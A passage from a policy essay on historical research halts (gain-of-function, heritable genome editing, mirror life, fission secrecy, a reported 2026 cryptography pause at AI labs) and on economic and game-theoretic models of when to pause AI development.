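The NIH also had to decide which experiments fell under the pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from a campaign group critical of this research, describes one disputed decision. An NIH committee allowed experiments with hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, because it judged that the pause did not cover them. Some of the hybrids later made mice with certain human genes sicker. Critics took this as proof that the work was gain-of-function research, while NIH officials maintained that it was not. Those viruses were too distantly related to the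 cause of COVID-19 to have started the pandemic, but the dispute shows a weakness in letting a funder decide which of its own grants a pause covers. The NIH had already judged the research worth paying for, so it had an interest in interpreting the pause narrowly.

In December 2017, after three years of review, the NIH lifted the funding pause. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ties the decision to a new framework under which the health department would examine proposals likely to create more dangerous potential pandemic pathogens. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some experts welcomed the change but said important questions remained, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

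The US government has since halted this research again, on a larger scale. In 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to stop or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function work, and they suspended 40. About half of these concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A permanent policy followed in 2026. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it applies to all pathogens, bars federal money for seven categories of experiment, and moves decisions from the funding agencies to an independent committee. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for five years. The 40 projects remain suspended. Applying similar controls to privately funded work would require an act of Congress.

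The independent committee removes the NIH's conflict of interest, but the broader rules have created other problems. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find the wording too vague. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters in an article carried by Huxiu that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall went further and said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

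### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. It could spare some families an inherited disease, but later generations would also inherit any mistakes. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing method that scientists developed in 2012, made it practical for ordinary laboratories. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad public agreement. They supported laboratory research on embryos. They had no authority to make anyone comply with their statement.

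In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter human cells. A third child followed in 2019. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash a father's sperm to keep him from passing on the virus, so the girls took on the risks of editing for little benefit.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade what He did but carried no serious penalty. Investigators found that he had raised his own money, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics certificate. He had also told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

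Other scientists disagreed about how to respond. In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on clinical use. It would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never agreed to a global moratorium, though many already had their own bans. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. The United States blocks trials indirectly, through a budget clause that stops its drug regulator from considering applications. Congress has to renew the clause each year.

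No one is publicly known to have produced another edited child, but money for the research is returning. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and another, Manhattan Genomics, was pursuing similar work. Both said they would establish safety before attempting a pregnancy. Even if they keep that promise, they could weaken the halt by doing the preparatory work that public funders have avoided, as private companies have done in geoengineering.

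### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that without predators it could spread even where suitable food was scarce.

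The warning carried weight because some of its authors had themselves worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They called for a moratorium on creating it until there was "compelling evidence for reassurance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. They also argued that stopping would do little harm to useful research. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The United Nations University likewise rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

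Researchers have so far given up almost nothing by halting work on mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, and the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is trying. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe supported early mirror biology, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Under its 2026 pathogen policy, the US government now refuses to fund work on mirror life, though no country has passed a law against it, according to Huxiu. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that other funders also restrict high-risk projects.

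Scientists still have to decide how close research may come to creating a living mirror cell. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life "is proving to be more difficult than you might think", even though nearly everyone agrees that nobody should build it. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, would be valuable for drug development but also a large step towards a mirror bacterium. The National Academies held a workshop on how to govern these intermediate steps. If scientists set the limit at the finished organism, they could do nearly all the dangerous preparation before reaching it. An earlier limit would be safer, but it would prevent more useful research and reduce the moratorium's current support.

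### The secrecy over nuclear fission

Time later compared the 1974 appeal by Berg's group to an episode in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. They did not ask anyone to stop the research. Physicists had just learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction could power a bomb.

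The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February 1939, suggesting that they withhold their results. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University to delay their papers, and British physicists offered to cooperate. Joliot refused, pointing out that some results had already appeared in the American press. His team would also have lost credit if it had waited and others had not. In April the team published an estimate that each uranium nucleus released 3.5 neutrons when it split. The estimate was too high, but it implied that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg alerted the German government, and the Columbia physicists saw no further point in withholding their papers.

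Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In October 1939 Joliot's team left its latest findings in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked the authors to delay publication. One withheld result was Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and could therefore help sustain a chain reaction. A German team got a discouraging result from less pure graphite, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree over how much this error mattered.

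Stopping publication can itself reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. The secrecy also did not slow the countries that practised it, since the United States had a bomb by 1945.

### The request to pause cryptography research

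In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, messages and other digital information private. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, reportedly wanted a small team working closely with its own staff to do any further work. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the account relied on unnamed sources.

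*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused. The NSA later disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). No terms were published, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies were supposed to stop or for how long.

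The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November and says Chen feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause. Their response was closer to the physicists' secrecy of 1940 than to Berg's moratorium. They also defended testing their models' ability to break codes, on the grounds that finding weaknesses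 early gives defenders time to act.

The companies were selective about what they kept secret. In July Anthropic had published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped discover, one on a proposed digital signature system and the other on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people already rely on, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

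Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so a halt would leave them trusting systems that nobody had tested against the new methods. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Many cryptographers with no such financial interest hold the same view about testing.

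Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her second point because it suggests that others with similar models could do the same. But the case for a short pause does not depend on containing discoveries forever. Defenders already have replacement "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. If a pause delayed a working attack by even a year, many more systems would be safe when the attack arrived. A pause would not protect messages that an adversary had already intercepted and stored, and it would be harmful if a rival found the attack first and kept it secret.

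The NSA also has its own interests. Faisal says the agency spent months running its own AI tests of encryption standards and closely guarded the results. If so, the reported request would have slowed the companies while the government continued. That might be the safest arrangement, but the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, and people outside the United States have no particular reason to trust it with a monopoly.

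### Why some halts held and others failed

These cases differ in how many people could do the work, who could stop them, and what else they could do instead.

| Halt | Who could do the work | Who could enforce it | Available substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Nobody | Other DNA experiments, then weakened bacteria | Held for seven months |
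| Bird flu, 2012–13 | A few specialist groups | Nobody at first | Other flu research | Held for a year |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Specialist virus laboratories | US government, over its grantees | Safer experiments for some questions | Held with ten exemptions and a disputed definition |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | National governments | Embryo testing for most inherited diseases | One known breach |
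| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Funders | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Not yet tested |
| Fission results, 1939–40 | A few teams | Nobody, then journals | None | Failed in 1939, mostly held in 1940 |
| Cryptography, 2026 | At least three companies | Unclear | Post-quantum encryption | Unknown |

A small field makes an agreement easier to reach, but does not ensure that it will hold. There were fewer physicists who could measure neutrons in early 1939 than biologists who observed Berg's moratorium, but Joliot's refusal still ended the physicists' agreement. The biologists all stopped at about the same time and expected to resume within a year, so no one lost a discovery by waiting. Joliot's team was about to publish when he received the request, and he had no assurance that its rivals would wait.

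Funders can stop researchers who need their money. The 2014 pause stopped projects that their leaders wanted to continue, which a letter from colleagues might not have done. But funders had little power over He Jiankui, who could pay for the work himself. In 1974 most molecular biologists depended on public grants, whereas the companies that do frontier cryptography research today do not.

The evidence for a narrow scope is more mixed. Berg's group asked for a pause narrow enough that biologists could continue most of their research. The suspensions of 2025 were so broad that they stopped work on tuberculosis, and even people who favour tighter rules now complain about the policy. But a narrow definition can allow dangerous work to continue, as critics say happened with the Wuhan experiments. Similarly, a ban on only finished mirror bacteria would allow nearly every step towards making them.

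Substitutes for the halted work probably help most in making a pause hold. Weakened bacteria let biologists do the recombinant DNA experiments they had postponed, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos, so few people need heritable editing. A country that wanted an atomic bomb had no substitute for a chain reaction. Substitutes reduce demand for a technology, but they don't remove the fame of developing it. He Jiankui edited embryos even though a simple alternative existed, because he wanted to be first.

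With only seven cases, it is hard to separate these causes. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was short and narrow, in a small field where most researchers knew each other, and any of these features might explain its success. The consequences of a breach differ more clearly. He's experiment affected three children, and other scientists condemned it, so the wider halt survived. Joliot's paper made his finding available to every physicist in the world, and no later agreement could undo that. A single breach may be enough to defeat a halt on publishing a discovery, or on an organism that can reproduce by itself.

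## When is a delay worth the benefits it postpones?

A delay is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it postpones. Suppose that waiting one more year to use a dangerous technology would lower the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. If the catastrophe would cost L, and the technology would have produced benefits worth B in that year, the delay pays when

Δp × L > B

The comparison is easiest when losses and benefits are both counted in lives. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion. If a technology would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million deaths, whereas extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. To be worthwhile, the delay therefore has to cut the risk of extinction by at least 60 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the technology would prevent only a tenth of deaths,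 a cut of about 0.07 points is enough.

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction to a fraction of a percentage point, but the test also works with proportional changes. If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, delaying the technology that prevents every death is worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 7%. For the technology that prevents a tenth of deaths, the threshold is 0.7%. Two people who value lives in the same way can therefore disagree about a pause because one thinks the risk is 2% and the other 20%, or because they disagree about how much a year of research would achieve.

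### What the simple test leaves out

Counting deaths gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Most people who die in a given year are old, so an ordinary cure would give them fewer extra years than extinction would take from everyone else. If the cure gave each of them ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay would fall from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2. But if the technology also stopped ageing, the figure would return to 0.7, because anyone who died during the delay would miss the same centuries of life that everyone else stood to gain.

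Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If their lives count, L becomes enormous and even a tiny reduction in risk can outweigh a year of deaths. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation before the technology can help. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that chance against the risk from AI. If the other dangers amounted to 0.1% a year, and safe AI would remove them, a delay would be worthwhile for as long as each year cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept a larger risk.

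The benefits may also be shared unequally. Extinction would kill everyone, but a treatment for ageing might reach only people in rich countries for decades. If only a tenth of the people who would otherwise die could get the treatment, a delay would again need to cut the risk by 0.07 points to be worthwhile.

Finally, B includes only the benefits that the delay postpones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that if companies stopped training new models, the existing ones would still produce enormous economic growth. He thinks people have barely begun to learn how to use them and would still be getting better at it after ten years. Reed pointed out that these gains were not yet visible in growth statistics, and Irving conceded that stronger models would do more things better and probably more cheaply. His argument is more convincing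 for office work than for medicine, since the cures people hope for may need models that don't exist yet. But new treatments also have to go through clinical trials. If those trials are holding a cure back, a year's pause in AI development might delay it by much less than a year.

### Bostrom's model of optimal timing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replaces the single year with a choice of launch date. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that writers who fear AI often make. He counts only the interests of people alive now (a "person-affecting" view), and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and that a failed one would kill everyone at once.

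His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* of extinction, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk that passed the test would be 33%.

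In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a reader that it would be "highly misleading" to say he concludes that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation behind that figure treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one, but most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. It also ignores how the gains and losses are distributed. Most importantly for a pause, it leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be much lower.

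His next model adds that option. The risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e⁻ʳᵗ. Meanwhile people die at an annual rate *m*₀ of 1/40, which would fall to an *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. These are some of the waits Bostrom obtained:

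| Risk removed per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is very high, because people die in the meantime and the launch becomes hardly any safer. Fast research also favours a fairly early launch, because it soon removes most of the danger. The longest delays make sense when research moves at an intermediate pace, reducing the risk enough to justify waiting but taking years to do so.

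The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths annually, over three times the real number. The actual rate is about 0.7%, because so many people are young, and it will rise only slowly as they age. With a 20% initial risk and research that removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, more than the 0.7 points that the simple test requires. With the actual death rate, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 12 years in this case, rather than eight months. He would still be right that people should launch immediately if the initial risk were 5% and research progressed at the same rate.

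The results also depend on how people value time and risk. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours an immediate launch. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries they might gain count for little. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, the best wait drops back to zero. Adding a moderate aversion to risk raises it to four years. Bostrom warns readers not to focus on the exact numbers.

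### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, safety research at this stage removes about 30% of the remaining risk in less than four months and another 25% over the following year, then slows down.

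Under some assumptions in Bostrom's model, the best time for a pause is after developers have built AGI but before they put it into wide use. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The best pause on reaching AGI is then about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The "swift" part comes from a version of the model in which the decision-maker chooses how fast to develop AGI as well as how long to pause. In that version, the best launch in the 20% case comes 3.7 years sooner than it would have by default.

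That conclusion depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than estimates from evidence. The burst is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a plan. But Irving gives a reason to doubt that relying on it would be safe. He expects AI to change in important ways as it passes human ability, and nobody yet has evidence from systems that have passed it. This is partly an argument for studying the real system, as Bostrom proposes. However, researchers would then be making their fastest progress when mistakes were most dangerous. Irving points out that developers can repeat a failed attempt to make a model more capable, whereas a serious enough failure to control one may be irreversible.

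A late pause may also be hard to achieve. Bostrom says that a leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but that current leads are a few months at most. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

In his most elaborate model, nobody knows the true risk when AGI arrives, and developers run periodic tests. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time, while one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. Developers can use these tests to identify a very dangerous system, but not to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests still help, because developers can launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results, and it works only if the people in charge will let a failed test change their decision.

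### Objections to the model

Most of Bostrom's critics object to the paper's person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the view correct on its own, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted this but answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

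Habryka has the stronger argument, because even a little concern for future people changes how long it is worth waiting. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and research that removes a tenth of it each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Every other wait grew by at least four years. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. He has left a full analysis of timing under that view for later work.

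The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that choice of priorities irresponsible. He suspects that Bostrom will disown the policy when critics attack it, while other people use the paper to justify racing ahead. He also objects that the model measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. He expects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, noting that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but argued that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. His answer addresses concern for living relatives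 but not the wish that humanity should continue.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When Kulveit raised a version of this objection, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds, and that such an analysis is useful for AI too, whoever ought to decide.

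A pause also raises a problem of consent. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A long delay would sacrifice some of them to benefit the young and healthy, and they might not agree to it. But extinction would take away everyone's chance to choose or change their minds, so it seems reasonable to ask for wider agreement before risking it than before postponing a benefit.

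Other readers questioned the assumption that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Bostrom finds that longer waits would make sense if ordinary medicine greatly reduced death rates, but he does not estimate how likely such a reduction is. He told one reader that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a slower approach to AI worthwhile. He thinks even the person-affecting view would favour much more caution if people became safe both individually and as a civilisation.

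### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs higher income against the risk of extinction. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. People must decide how long to use it before they stop for good.

Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the annual risk of extinction, and *v*(*c*) the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. One more year of AI brings a gain proportional to *g*, while the expected loss is proportional to *δ* times the value of life. People should therefore stop when

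*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

With Jones's numbers, *g*/*δ* is 10. He estimates that Americans currently value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so at first the growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, each additional purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The value of a year of life therefore rises relative to annual consumption, and once it reaches ten times consumption, they should stop taking the risk.

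How long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, as a logarithmic function implies, they should use AI for 40 years. By then they would be about 55 times richer, but would have run a one in three risk of extinction. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how fast it falls, is 2 instead of 1, people should stop after four and a half years. They would then be 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%.

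As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate a much greater total risk if AI also saves lives. A rich person gains little from buying more things, but an extra year of life remains valuable however rich they are. So people have good reason to be cautious if they expect AI mainly to make them wealthier, but more reason to take a risk if they expect it to cure diseases.

Jones's model is less useful for deciding on a pause, because its annual risk is constant. Waiting doesn't make AI safer in the model, so the only choice is between using it and giving it up. But the main reason to pause is the hope that safety research will reduce the risk.

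### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning about risk

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), consider a new technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that adopted it would be unable to switch back and would suffer lasting damage. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

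Suppose that *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, and *D* is the lasting damage to an industry that has adopted it. In a simplified model, the industry should adopt the technology when a year's gain from using it exceeds *μλD*. If *μ* starts at 50% and *λ* is 10% a year, ten years without a disaster reduce *μ* to about 27%, which nearly halves the expected damage. Industries where a failure would do great harm should therefore wait until those where it would do little harm have adopted the technology.

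Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage it might do is large and grows with its productivity. An industry that waits a year gives up only that year's gain, but one that gets stuck with a harmful technology suffers more damage each year. With a discount rate of 5%, damage that grows by 2% a year has a present value of 33 times the first year's damage. If it grows by 4% a year, the present value is 100 times the first year's damage.

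Companies will tend to adopt the technology too early, because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for the whole economy would help but would usually not be enough, since the risks differ between industries. This supports restricting particular uses of AI more than stopping its development. Their case for waiting also depends on learning more about the risks in the meantime. Ten years without serious harm from today's chatbots would be weak evidence that a much more capable system is safe.

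### What past delays have cost

Estimating the harm from a past delay requires a guess about what would have happened without it. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the best-known estimate for medicines. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and found that the number had fallen from about 40 a year to 16. He then used drug sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and subtracted the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

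Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law, but companies may also have run out of easy discoveries, or become more careful after thalidomide. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. The law therefore probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all of it. Sales are also a poor guide to a medicine's value, because patients and doctors often can't tell how well it works, which was the reason for the law.

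Golden Rice is the most cited case among genetically modified crops, which several governments slowed through their approval rules. Scientists engineered it to supply vitamin A, which many poor children lack, leaving them vulnerable to blindness and fatal infections. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because approval was delayed. They treated approval as an irreversible decision that a government might sensibly postpone to wait for more information. On that basis, they calculated that the government must have believed the drawbacks amounted to at least $199 million a year, and they took this figure as a measure of the opposition's influence.

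This estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from about 2000. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and scientists did not announce a much richer version until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding grain* (2016) that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties with good enough yields. If they are right, much of the harm came from technical difficulties that no regulator could have removed. The Philippines approved cultivation in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, so later delays there are easier to blame on opponents. Estimates of the harm from pausing AI would have the same problem, because nobody knows when a cure would have arrived without the pause.

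Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity reactors produced by the deaths per unit of electricity from the fossil fuels, mostly coal, that would have replaced it. Their death rates could be too high or too low by a factor of about four. The choice of substitute affects the estimate even more, because coal kills about ten times as many people as gas per unit of electricity.

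Kharecha and Hansen measured the benefit of the reactors that companies built, but not the benefit lost when public opposition and rising costs prevented others. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Peter Lang estimated that continuing to expand construction at its early pace could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. That assumption is very generous, because new industries rarely keep growing at their early rates. Even so, spread over 40 years, his figure comes to about 240,000 deaths a year. By the simple test, a delay that led to that many deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points a year. A technology that prevented every death would save about 250 times as many people.

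## Why would rivals keep an agreement to stop?

Even if a delay would benefit the whole world, each country might benefit more by continuing while the others wait. Whether an agreement can survive that temptation depends partly on how dangerous the countries think the technology is. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

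Suppose that two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to stop developing a powerful technology. On a scale where a catastrophe that destroys both is worth 0, each gets 60 if both stop. A country that continues alone gets 100, because it comes to dominate the other, which gets 20. If both continue, they pay for a race that neither wins, and each gets 40. These numbers are only illustrative. If the technology carries no risk of catastrophe, the results are as follows, with A's first:

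| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 60, 60 | 20, 100 |
| **A continues** | 100, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B stops, A gets 100 by continuing and only 60 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 40 by continuing and only 20 by stopping. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 40 each, although both could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains, arms races can take this form even among states that would all prefer peace, because no authority above them can enforce their promises.

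Now suppose that if either country continues, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both. Every result except the one where both stop falls by half:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A continues** | 50, 10 | 20, 20 |

A still prefers to continue if B does, but if B stops, A now prefers to stop. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. Stopping together is stable because neither country gains by leaving the agreement. Racing is stable too, so the countries can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

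With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk of catastrophe passes 40%, because continuing alone is then worth less than 60. If winning alone were worth 300, the risk would have to pass 80%. The two countries must also agree that the risk is high enough. If B thinks it is only 10%, B expects to get 90 by continuing alone, so it will continue. A will then continue too, however high it thinks the risk is.

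Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is already an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They think the only strategic reason to race is the hope of a decisive military advantage, and that a technology that powerful would also bring the greatest risks of war and loss of control. But on the numbers above, leaders who put the risk at only 5% or 10% are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

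A country's choice also depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* considers a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser comes to no harm. If A expected B to treat it well after winning, losing without a catastrophe might be worth 50 to A. The 50% risk of catastrophe would reduce that to 25. Racing would give A only 20, so A should stop even if B continues.

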